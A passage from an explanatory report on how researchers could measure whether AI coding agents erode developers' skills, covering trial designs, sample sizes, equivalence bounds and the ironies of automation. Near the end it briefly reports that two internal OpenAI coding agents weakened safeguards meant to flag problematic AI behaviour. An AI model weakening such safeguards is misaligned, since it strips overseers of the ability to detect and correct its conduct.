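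Teams still waiting for agents provide the comparison. If a company-wide change such as a reorganisation lowers the scores of teams that already have agents, it should lower the waiting teams' scores too. The method works only if the waiting teams don't start using agents early or change how they work in anticipation.

This plan has a serious weakness for studying deskilling. The loss should be greatest among people who have used agents longest, but only six teams reach two years of use, and they do so at the fifth test, when every team has agents. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) explains that a final round like this can show only differences between shorter and longer use, not how far either group's skills have fallen.

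The standard analysis can also produce a badly wrong answer, because it treats the effect as immediate and constant. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that when the effect changes over time, this analysis estimates a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure, and some of the weights can be negative. The table applies their formula to the 24-team plan, with invented losses that grow over time. It uses a correlation of 0.5 between a team's average scores in different rounds, which Kenny and colleagues consider reasonable for such trials.

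| Time with agents | True effect on debugging score | Weight in the standard analysis | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −1 | 0.90 | −0.9 |
| 12 months | −3 | 0.30 | −0.9 |
| 18 months | −6 | −0.05 | +0.3 |
| 24 months | −10 | −0.15 | +1.5 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **0.0** |

The true losses average five points and reach ten, but the analysis would on average report no effect. This happens because it partly compares teams that have just received agents with teams that already have them. When the early teams keep getting worse, the analysis treats part of their decline as a trend affecting everyone and subtracts it.

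Researchers can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure. That makes the results much noisier, but leaving some teams without agents until the end of the study helps. In Halkiewicz and Alexeev's calculations for 24 groups and five rounds, estimating the effects separately gave 2.27 times the variance of the standard analysis. Keeping four groups without the tool throughout reduced that to 1.52 times. They report that estimates of long-term effects are usually even more precise when one set of groups gets the tool at the start and the rest don't get it until the study is over.

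Researchers also cannot rely on a statistical check to show whether the effect is constant. Halkiewicz and Alexeev re-examined a trial of support for tuberculosis patients at 18 clinics and found no sign that the effect changed over time. But their check had only a 37% chance of detecting a change large enough to make the usual margin of error seriously misleading.

Few software companies still have 24 teams without agents. A company could instead introduce the next increase in delegation in stages, for example by letting agents merge their own changes without human review. The trial would measure how the additional delegation affects skill, but not any loss that happened earlier.

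### Comparing firms that adopt at different times

When nobody will let chance decide, researchers can compare firms that adopted agents with firms that had not. Suppose developers at an adopting firm score 72 on debugging before adoption and 67 three years later, while developers at a firm without agents go from 69 to 67. Both firms now score 67, so a single test would show nothing. The difference-in-differences method compares the changes:

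effect = (67 − 72) − (67 − 69) = −5 − (−2) = −3

Ageing and staff turnover lowered scores by two points at the firm without agents. If they would have done the same at the adopting firm, agents account for the other three points of its decline. Economists call this condition parallel trends. Researchers can partly check it by testing both firms several times before either adopts agents, but similar past trends don't guarantee similar future ones. For example, a firm might adopt agents during a round of cost-cutting that also drives out its best debuggers, and earlier tests wouldn't reveal that.

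Firms usually adopt AI at different times, which creates the same problem as the staged roll-out. In a hypothetical example, debugging scores would have stayed at 70 at every firm without AI. Agents lower a firm's scores by two points in the first year and by eight points in total by the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early firm (adopts after the year 1 test) | 70 | 68 | 62 |
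| Late firm (adopts after the year 2 test) | 70 | 70 | 68 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early firm drops by two points and the late firm doesn't change, which correctly gives an effect of −2. Between years 2 and 3, the late firm drops by two points and the early firm, now the comparison, drops by six, which gives −2 − (−6) = +4. The conventional statistical model averages the two estimates, so agents appear to have improved debugging by one point, although every true effect was negative.

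Economists call the second calculation a "forbidden comparison". Researchers can easily make it by accident because the standard software does it automatically. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) surveyed the problem in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* and found that 26 of 100 highly cited articles in a leading economics journal had used the type of model that can go wrong in this way. Newer methods compare adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted. Researchers studying losses that build up over years should regard these methods as essential.

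In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with 1,380 similar projects that never did. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's history and matched projects on their activity in the six months before adoption. The number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month. That gain was gone after two months, but the code remained 41% more complex. The study measured code rather than developers' skills, but researchers could apply the same method to test scores.

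He and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison projects probably contained code from earlier AI tools, so their results show what Cursor added to ordinary practice in 2024 and early 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) partly addresses this by separating projects that showed signs of using AI code editors before adopting agents from those that did not. A study of developers' skills in 2026 would have more trouble finding a suitable comparison group, because firms that still keep agents out, perhaps for security reasons, may employ different people on different work, and their developers may use chatbots at home.

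Comparing heavy users with light users, the obvious fallback, can also give the wrong answer. Suppose one firm's developers start delegating half their debugging and lose four points. Another firm's developers, who are less experienced, delegate only a quarter and lose five. Using the second firm as the comparison gives −4 − (−5) = +1, which suggests that more delegation protected the first firm's developers. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille warn about this problem whenever the comparison group also receives some of the treatment. Researchers would have to compare firms that started with similar developers, or measure how much skill each group loses for a given amount of delegation.

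### Bans and outages

Developers sometimes lose access to AI for reasons unrelated to research. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in April 2023, developers there lost it involuntarily while those in neighbouring countries kept it, so economists could compare the two groups.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after. Users with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce some output on the first two working days of the ban. The study found little change among experienced users, but it counted anyone with an account from before 2017 as experienced.

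*Beyond Code* looked at 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over about four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Italian users' output fell by 6.4% when they lost ChatGPT, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. The researchers argue that four days is too short to see the effects on work that takes weeks. That objection is fair, but a longer window also gives people more time to get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for tools that hide a user's location and in the use of a network that does so.

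None of these results measures deskilling. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so even its first users had little time to lose skills. Under the pessimistic version of the practice model, a developer would lose about 5% of a skill in that time. The drop in output reflects how much work the tool was doing and how much the sudden change disrupted people. The drop in new languages doesn't measure skill well either, because a developer who writes Rust with ChatGPT's help may know very little Rust.

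Interruptions are more useful when researchers compare past users with people who never had the tool. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) report in *The Economics of Generative AI* that during outages at the call centre described earlier, past users of the AI assistant still outperformed workers who had never had it. They take this as evidence that the system did not deskill the workforce. This is the right comparison, but the outages lasted between a few minutes and a few hours. To study developers, researchers could prepare a short debugging task and, as soon as the next outage begins, send it to a group they already test every year. They could then compare people who had delegated debugging for three years with people who had done so for one.

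### When the tool changes during the study

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI coding tool changes while researchers study it. Cursor introduced agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025, in the middle of the period that He and colleagues studied. Their main results held when they separately analyzed projects that adopted Cursor before and after these changes. Over a three-year study of skill, the changes would be much larger. A developer who began with autocomplete might end by supervising several agents, so "three years of AI use" would cover very different amounts of lost practice.

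Researchers can deal with some of this by logging each month what share of debugging, code reading and design each developer handed over to AI, whatever product they used. A finding that developers who stop searching for the causes of bugs get worse at it would still be useful after the product was no longer in use. Researchers should not treat these shares as if they had been randomly assigned, because people still choose how much to delegate. The log can help them interpret the results of a comparison that has a stronger design.

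A trial could compare policies on AI use rather than test a particular tool. One group would be allowed to use whatever AI tools the company offers at the time, and the other would use none. The trial would then measure the effect of that policy over a period such as 2027 to 2030, and readers would have to judge how far the result applies to later tools. Keeping one version of an agent for the whole study would make the result easier to interpret, but hardly anyone would still be using that version by the end.

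Staggered starts help separate the effect of longer use from the effect of stronger tools. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) distinguishes exposure time, which runs from when a group starts using something, from calendar time. When everyone starts together, the two are the same. Suppose developers who started using agents in 2027 lost two points on a skills test after one year, and those who started in 2028 lost five after one year. Both groups had the same exposure, so if the developers were similar to begin with, the difference suggests that the newer agents took over more of the work. If all of them had started in 2027, nobody could tell whether a steeper loss in the second year came from accumulated disuse or from better agents. This is a good reason to accept the complications of a staged roll-out, provided that some teams without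 agents remain for comparison.

### What results would establish deskilling?

The participants need an unaided score from before they relied heavily on AI. After that, the case for deskilling rests on four results.

If AI erodes skills, developers who use it should do worse without it than comparable developers who have kept working by hand, and the gap should grow the longer they use it. A loss of motivation or the shock of losing a tool could lower performance within days, but skills take time to fade from disuse. The loss eventually levels off in the earlier practice model, so a gap that stops widening after three years would not refute deskilling.

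The loss should be greatest in the skills that people delegated. Someone who lets agents find the cause of every bug but still reads the agents' code closely should lose more skill at debugging than at reading code. Ageing, burnout or a dislike of tests would probably lower both. Some loss will probably spread to other skills, particularly if reading code depends on writing it, so researchers should look for a clear difference between skills even if all of them decline. The gap should also remain after the half-day warm-up described earlier.

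To use invented numbers, a convincing result might be that, after a warm-up, developers who delegate their debugging score three points below comparable colleagues after one year, six after two and eight after three, while their comprehension scores stay within a point. Researchers should also compare the developers' scores with their own earlier ones, to check that the gap reflects a loss and not impaired skill formation.

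If developers who had delegated debugging for years did as well on a debugging test as comparable colleagues who had not, that would be evidence against deskilling, provided the study was large enough to detect a loss that matters. If they did worse, but the gap was as wide in the first month as in the third year or disappeared after half a day's work, it would point to adjustment or motivation. If the gap were equally large in skills they still practised every day, something other than lost practice would be the more likely cause.

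The table compares the designs on these requirements. Researchers can add a warm-up and separate tests for each skill to any planned study, but rarely to a study of a ban or an outage.

| Design | Gap against comparable developers | Growth with exposure | Concentrated in delegated skills | Survives a warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group followed over time | No comparison group | Shows change over time, but ageing and promotion can cause it too | Yes, if each skill has its own test | Yes |
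| Random assignment to AI or none | Strongest, if people stay without AI | Yes, for as long as they do | Yes | Yes |
| Random assignment to AI-free practice | Compares more practice with less, and everyone uses AI | Shows whether the benefit of practice grows | Yes, especially if chance also decides which skill people practise | Yes |
| Random withdrawal and return | Compares regular users with and without AI for some months | Mostly shows recovery | Yes | Yes, the first days without AI serve as the warm-up |
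| Staged roll-out in random order | Yes, until the last teams start | Only if some teams wait until the end | Yes | Yes |
| Firms adopting at different times | Only if their scores would otherwise have moved in parallel | Yes, with firms that have not adopted as the comparison | Yes | Yes |
| Bans and outages | Often good, but for output and not skill | No | Rarely | No |

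## How many developers, and how many months, would a convincing study need?

Even a well-designed study can miss a real loss of skill if it has too few people or ends too soon. If a trial randomly assigns developers to work with or without AI, and tests them without AI at the start and end, the number of developers it needs depends mostly on how small a loss it should be able to detect.

### The basic calculation

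Suppose researchers want to detect a skill loss of 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2). A loss that size would move the median developer to about the 42nd percentile of the original group. On the scale that Jørgensen and colleagues used for their 104 professionals, that developer's chance of solving a task of average difficulty would fall from 47% to about 42%.

Two groups of developers will differ a little by chance even if AI does nothing. In standard deviations, the typical size of this chance difference, the standard error, is:

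standard error = √(2(1 − r²) / n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the 2 is there because both groups add chance variation. As before, r is the retest correlation. The first test predicts a share r² of the variation in final scores, so subtracting that share leaves only 1 − r².

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, so they ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

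n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (1 − r²) / d²

With d = 0.2 and r = 0.7, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.51 / 0.04, or about 200 developers per group. Without the first test, it would be 392. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007) derived the 1 − r² factor in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* and found it accurate for groups of 25 or more in thousands of simulated trials. In their example, an arthritis trial that also had r = 0.7, using the first measurement cut the number of patients needed from 126 to 64.

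The assumed r of 0.7 would be unrealistically high for a short test. A test with few tasks measures each person poorly, which lowers r and also makes the measured loss less precise. Under the earlier formula for test error, detecting a true loss of 0.2 would take about 144 people per group with a twenty-task test and about 490 with a five-task test, even if nobody's skill changed for any other reason. Adding tasks may therefore be cheaper than adding people.

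### People who break the rules or leave

As in the earlier example of secret AI use, the measured difference between the groups shrinks when developers break the study's rules. If 25% of the no-AI group use AI anyway and 10% of the AI group hardly touch it, the difference falls to 0.65 of its true size (1 − 0.25 − 0.10). The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so researchers have to divide the original sample size by 0.65², as Penn State's *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* explains. This raises the number of developers per group from 200 to 474.

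These rates are not pessimistic, since some people break even short bans on AI, and a three-year ban would be much harder to keep. In the second pilot of the Trio trial, about a quarter of the no-AI group broke the rules, though they had to avoid AI for only about an hour. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimated that 13% of the comparison group in its online experiment had used AI, based partly on sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. Its figures imply that about one in six people given AI didn't use it.

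Some participants will leave before the final test. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an online experiment in which only five of 720 people failed to finish. But Vella and Blincoe lost 40% of their engineers over six months, keeping 95 of 158, even though they asked for only two 15-minute questionnaires. To end with 474 people per group after losing 40%, a study would have to start with 474 / 0.6, or 790 per group.

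| Assumptions | Developers per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.2, everyone follows the rules and stays | 200 | 400 |
| 25% of the no-AI group use AI, 10% of the AI group don't | 474 | 948 |
| 40% of both groups also leave | 790 | 1,580 |
| As in the row above, but half of the no-AI group use AI | About 2,080 | About 4,170 |
| As in the 1,580 row, but the loss is only 0.1 | About 3,160 | About 6,310 |

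The Trio trial, apparently the largest so far to test how working programmers form a coding skill, had 52 people. That was reasonable for its purpose, because Shen and Tamkin expected a large effect of 0.85 standard deviations, half of what they had seen in their last pilot. Detecting an effect that large without a first test takes only 22 people per group. But a trial with 26 people per group would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. Any statistically significant loss it found would have to be at least 0.54, nearly three times the true loss.

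The formulas treat each problem separately, but the developers who break the rules may also be the ones who drop out. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, therefore recommends simulating the whole study beforehand, including dropout, outside AI use and changes in the AI models. Fan is planning a study that would link students' conversations with AI to later unaided tests, and advises preparing for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which would require thousands of participants.

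### When the missing people are different

A larger sample makes up for missing people only if those people resemble the ones who remain. METR's second study, begun in August 2025, shows how serious this problem can be. Many of its developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, four of them take two hours each and the other six still take ten, so AI saves 32 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the study will find that AI saves no time, however many such developers take part.

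METR's raw estimates showed AI cutting task time by 18% among the ten developers who had also been in its first study, and by 4% among the 47 newcomers. Both uncertainty ranges included a small slowdown. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because some developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

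In a trial of deskilling, the bias would probably make the harm look smaller than it is. If half of all developers delegate heavily to AI and would lose eight points on a debugging test, and the other half delegate moderately and would lose two, the average loss is five points. But if three-quarters of the heavy delegators refuse to risk being assigned to work without AI, and only a quarter of the moderate ones do, the volunteers will lose 3.5 points on average. Recruiting ten times as many people would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too low for the profession because it would describe only the kind of developer who volunteers.

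People who leave after random assignment can also make the two groups unlike each other. Schulz and Grimes, in *Sample size slippages in randomised trials*, warn that any such loss causes bias unless it is random, which they consider unlikely. If it is random, even unequal dropout causes little bias. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the estimate stayed almost exactly right when 40% of one group and 20% of the other left at random. Dropout is more serious when people leave because of how they are doing, as when a developer skips the second test because the first one was embarrassing.

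Researchers can check how much unequal dropout could affect a result. Liu and colleagues' reading experiment ended with 85 people in the AI group and 83 in the comparison group, so they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group and found that the gap remained. A larger difference in dropout is harder to handle. Suppose that after three years 65% of the AI group return for the final test, but only 55% of the no-AI group do. About 15% of the AI group's returners may then be people who would have quit if they had been in the other group, and nobody knows whether they are the best or the worst performers. Removing the top 15% lowers the AI group's average by about 0.28 standard deviations, and removing the bottom 15% instead raises it by the same amount. Either shift is larger than the 0.2 that the researchers set out to detect. First-test scores could narrow that range, but keeping the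 dropout rates equal would help more than recruiting several hundred extra people.

A run-in, which *Inclusion of patients in clinical trial analysis* suggests for medical trials, could reduce dropout. Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers could ask all volunteers to work without AI for two weeks and enrol only those who manage it. This would make the comparison between groups more trustworthy, but it would also exclude the developers who depend most on AI and leave a less typical sample, so researchers should report how many volunteers failed the run-in and how much work they had been delegating to AI.

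### Why six months is too short

The length of a study matters as much as its size, because a slow loss may still be tiny when a short study ends. In one version of the earlier decay model, an experienced developer keeps 30% of their old practice and skill fades by 0.5% a month. If we assume that one standard deviation among experienced developers equals 0.2 on the model's scale, the loss is about 0.017 standard deviations a month at first. That is roughly a fifth of the rate *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives for accuracy in newly trained skills that people stop using.

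| Length of study | Skill remaining | Loss in standard deviations | Developers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.98 | 0.10 | 800 |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.40 | 50 |
| 36 months | 0.88 | 0.58 | 24 |

The last column assumes that everyone follows the rules and stays in the study, and that r remains 0.7, although people's scores will drift apart over time. Nobody has measured the model's rates for developers, so the exact numbers mean little. If the true loss were half as fast, every figure in the last column would be about four times as large. The pattern is more dependable. A six-month study with 200 people per group would probably detect no loss, and the researchers might conclude that experts are safe when they were on course to lose more than half a standard deviation in three years.

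Testing people more often doesn't solve this. Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, give formulas for comparing how fast two groups change. Tripling a study's length while keeping the same number of tests makes the error variance in each person's estimated rate of change nine times smaller. By the same formulas, if the rate is steady, two tests three years apart estimate it with about 23 times less error variance than seven monthly tests over half a year. Adding tests at years one and two reduces the variance by only another 10%.

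Extra waves help most with the shape of the change, such as whether a loss is levelling off. They also let researchers use scores from people who leave midway, and they show whether a gap appeared too early for disuse to explain it. Each extra test gives participants more practice at the test, though, and another chance to quit. A reasonable schedule might be:

| Month | Who takes part | What they do | Purpose |
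|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | All the skill tests, in two sittings two weeks apart | Records the starting level and the test's own error |
| 3 | A random quarter of each group | Half a day's warm-up, then a debugging test | Reveals a gap too early to come from slow decay |
| 12 and 24 | Everyone | Warm-up, then debugging and comprehension tests | Shows whether the gap grows |
| 36 | Everyone | A task with no preparation, all the skill tests after a warm-up, then ten hours of practice and a retest | Gives the main result and separates rustiness from lasting loss |
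| 60 | Everyone who will return | Warm-up, then all the skill tests | Shows whether the loss has levelled off |

With 790 people per group, testing a random quarter would be enough to detect an early gap of about 0.3, even if some people break the rules. The test at month 60 is expensive but useful, because the two kinds of expert in the earlier model have the same skill after two years and differ by only 0.04 on the model's scale even after five, which is 0.2 standard deviations under the assumption above.

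### Showing that no important loss occurred

If the final scores show no significant difference, the researchers still can't say that AI did no harm, because the study may have been too small to detect any. People often make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect", almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

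An equivalence test can rule out a skill loss large enough to matter, though no study can show that the loss is exactly zero. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that matters, such as 0.2 standard deviations. They then test separately whether the true difference is above −0.2 and whether it is below +0.2. If both tests succeed, they can treat the groups as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

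Suppose the AI group scores 0.05 lower at the end. With 219 people per group and r = 0.7, the interval runs from about −0.16 to +0.06, so the researchers can rule out an important loss. With 26 people per group and no first test, the interval for the same difference runs from about −0.51 to +0.41, which is compatible with serious deskilling, no change or a real gain. A very large study might find a real loss that is too small to matter, with an interval from −0.12 to −0.04, for example.

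According to Lakens, an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.2 needs 429 people per group for 80% power, assuming the true difference is zero. The first test reduces this to the 219 in the example. Researchers who only want to rule out a loss of skill can drop the upper bound and would then need about 158 per group.

Participants who ignore their assignment are a bigger problem in an equivalence test than in a search for harm. They make the groups more alike, which makes harm harder to find, so any harm that researchers do find is credible. In an equivalence test, the same effect can make AI look harmless when it isn't. If AI truly lowers skill by 0.3 and rule-breaking shrinks the difference to 65% of its size, researchers will see 0.195, just inside the bound of 0.2. They should therefore shrink the bound by the same proportion, to 0.13. That raises the required sample from 219 people per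 group to about 520, or about 860 per group at the start if 40% leave.

### Choosing the smallest loss that matters

The whole plan depends on this bound, and researchers can't derive it from statistics. Lakens suggests that researchers with nothing else to go on should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, but that would be a poor rule here. With 100 people per group and no baseline test, the bound would be 0.41, so a study could conclude that AI is harmless even if the typical developer had dropped from the 50th percentile to the 34th. *Designing Against Deskilling* set its bound at 0.30 in advance. That seems sensible for an effect that appears within one session, but too lenient for a loss that may keep growing for a decade.

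For developers, it would be better to base the largest acceptable drop in test score on its practical consequences. In a pilot study, researchers could give developers the skill test and have them repair realistic failures, then estimate how much longer a repair takes for each drop in score. They could also ask people who run production systems what delay they would accept. If those people would accept outages lasting 10% longer but not 25% longer, the researchers could use the pilot data to convert that limit into a drop in test score. The acceptable drop may differ by skill. A small decline in the ability to spot faulty AI code could let many bugs reach customers, whereas a somewhat slower search for the cause of a minor bug may do little harm.

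Whoever chooses the bound should do so before seeing any results. A company that sells coding agents has a reason to prefer a wide bound, and a critic of AI has a reason to prefer one too narrow for any affordable study to satisfy. A panel of employers, developers and researchers from both camps could choose it.

### Teams, pay and a plan fixed in advance

The figure of 790 per group assumes that chance assigns individuals. Assigning whole teams would help people follow the rules, but teammates resemble each other because they share a codebase, a manager and habits. Statisticians multiply the sample by a design effect:

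design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people tested in each team, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. If teams of eight shrink to about five by the final test and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.2, and the study needs about 950 developers, or 119 teams, per group. Testing everyone at the start helps in these trials too, because the analysis can then account for some of the pre-existing differences between people and teams, as R-bloggers' *The design effect of a cluster randomized trial with baseline measurements* (2021) explains.

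Pay influences who joins a study and who stays. Six hours of tests in each of the four main waves, at METR's original rate of $150 an hour, would cost $3,600 per person and at most $5.7 million for 1,580 people. That is a lot for a study of programmers but not for an industry this size. Paying 790 developers to give up AI would cost far more, about $230 million over three years at the $96,000 each per year calculated earlier. A trial of this size is therefore realistic only if employers run it on their own staff, or if it uses a milder contrast, such as a staged roll-out or a few protected hours of practice by hand. The milder contrast would need more people because its effect would be smaller.

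Both groups should receive the same pay for the same tests, with a large share held back until the final test, so that neither group has more reason to leave. Part of the pay should depend on correct answers, because a flat fee, such as Shen and Tamkin's, gives a tired participant no financial reason to keep looking for a bug.

Researchers should publicly register their analysis plan before the first test. With three skills, five waves and several ways of handling missing participants, they could easily find a comparison that supports the result they hoped for. The plan should name the main skill and wave, the equivalence bound, how the analysis will handle people who leave, and which starting characteristics it will adjust for. Borm and colleagues stress choosing these characteristics in advance, because choosing them after seeing the data can produce spurious results.

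If researchers count a decline in any one of debugging, comprehension or design as deskilling, they have three chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm risk among the three tests, which raises the required sample from 790 to roughly 1,050 developers per group. Researchers could avoid this increase by making debugging the main outcome, since agents have probably taken over more of it than of code reading, and reporting the other two as supporting evidence.

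## Would lost skill matter if the tools stay available?

Even an exact measurement of lost skill would not show whether the loss matters. If agents are always available and can do whatever developers have forgotten, a decline in unaided debugging may matter no more than a decline in handwriting. Some developers think software is heading that way. Others think that the work left to people becomes harder and more important as agents improve.

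### Will hand-written code go the way of assembly language?

Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out each instruction for the processor. Compilers, which translate more readable languages into those instructions, met resistance from programmers who said they could write more efficient code by hand. According to Haldar, they had a point, because early compilers sometimes produced verbose or slow code. In a 1965 briefing for managers, Honeywell admitted that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat COBOL, a language for business software, but asked how many such programmers a typical firm could find or even needed. Compilers soon improved, IBM's Fortran compiler came close to hand-written code in many cases, and the objection faded. Few developers today could write a large program in assembly, and employers rarely ask them to.

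*Read the code* (2026), a blog post, quotes an online discussion in which the developer Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that "these agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming". Developers don't inspect a compiler's output, and he expects them to stop reading AI-written code too. One of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was, and the engineer didn't think it would. On this view, Ben has swapped a skill he no longer needs for new ones, such as describing a feature precisely and dividing work among agents. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes the same shift, in which engineers design the conditions under which agents write software and remain responsible for the result.

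*Read the code* replies that compilers are deterministic, so a C programmer can be confident that the machine code is correct. But even a deterministic agent would have to fill gaps in its instructions. A C program already specifies exactly what should happen, whereas "let customers return part of an order" doesn't specify what to do if the bank never responds. The agent has to choose, and somebody has to notice what it chose. A developer can catch some of these choices by testing the program, but only if they think of cases like this one.

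The compiler argument is therefore most convincing for the skill of turning a clear plan into working code. Malouf, a software engineer with more than ten years of experience, seems to have lost that skill. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes a simple coding test that ended almost at once. Malouf could have taught the solution but couldn't write it in Java, while the "high-level architectural know-how was still there". This was one person's unscored test, with no warm-up, so it may show rustiness rather than lost skill. If the account is typical, though, much of the early loss would be in the skill that agents replace best.

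### Bainbridge's ironies

The opposing argument predates generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left people to watch the system and take over when it failed. One irony is that designers who think operators are unreliable and want to remove them still leave them the tasks they can't work out how to automate.

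Taking over requires skills that fade when operators don't use them, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does, and they start with little idea of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators working by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

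Monitoring is also hard, because people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour, even when highly motivated. If the company installed the system because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also be unable to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by working manually, and that the next generation would not have them. Most of today's senior developers are like those first operators in that they learned to program before generative AI.

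Better automation may require more operator training because operators so rarely have to step in, which is a problem for the compiler argument. Suppose a developer gives agents 10 tasks a day and they finish 46% of them, leaving about five for the developer to finish. If the agents improve to 90% and the developer gives them 50 tasks, five are still left, but they are probably harder and involve code the developer has never read.

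In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They describe users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, and cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are rational when agents are usually right, which is partly why they are hard to give up. The article is a position paper, and much of its evidence of fading skill comes from other fields or from people's own reports.

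Bainbridge thought a system should shut itself down when stopping the process is simple and cheap. Software often allows something similar, unlike a chemical plant or an aircraft, because developers can restore yesterday's version of a program within minutes. If the shop undoes its refund release, the double refunds stop, and Ben can spend a week finding the cause with an agent's help. Lost skill matters more when going back is impossible or difficult, for example because the new version has already changed millions of customer records.

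### What agents finish without help

OpenAI has published some of the best data on whether developers still need to step in, based on the work its own researchers give to agents. The latest figures came out in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

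| Tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents | Period | Estimated success without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Checking training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% figure as agents failing 75% of such tasks. But the 25% counts only successes that needed no human help, so the other 75% must include some tasks that people and agents completed together. OpenAI reported in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

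These figures are evidence against the claim that nobody needs to supervise agents now. They are weaker evidence about the future, since the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase doesn't isolate how much the agents improved. The tasks also come from AI research, and other work, such as an online shop's code, could be easier or harder for an agent.

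Human intervention doesn't necessarily use the skills that developers fear losing. A person might read the code and find the fault, or just tell the agent to try something else. Some of OpenAI's evidence suggests that agents are taking over debugging. Several teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions.

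Other evidence suggests that people direct agents better if they understand computing. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, asked 100 students to build small web applications by describing them to an AI, without seeing the code. Students who knew more computer science built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), even after accounting for general reasoning ability. Writing skill also helped (0.29). But the computer science correlation explains only about 15% of the differences between students, and the study didn't test whether professionals direct agents worse once their own skills fade. Malouf, who forgot the Java but remembered the design, might direct an agent as well as before.

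Supervisors also have to catch code that works but shouldn't be there. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", something only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A developer who only checks whether the program runs would miss both problems.

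The more serious risk of lost skill is that developers will no longer notice when an available agent is wrong. One of Anthropic's engineers feared this more than losing the ability to work independently. Being unable to work during an outage is easier to solve, since keeping a second company's agent as a backup would deal with most outages. The skills most worth protecting are therefore finding the causes of problems, reading code critically and judging designs. Fluency in syntax can probably fade without much harm.

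### Who bears the cost of lost skill

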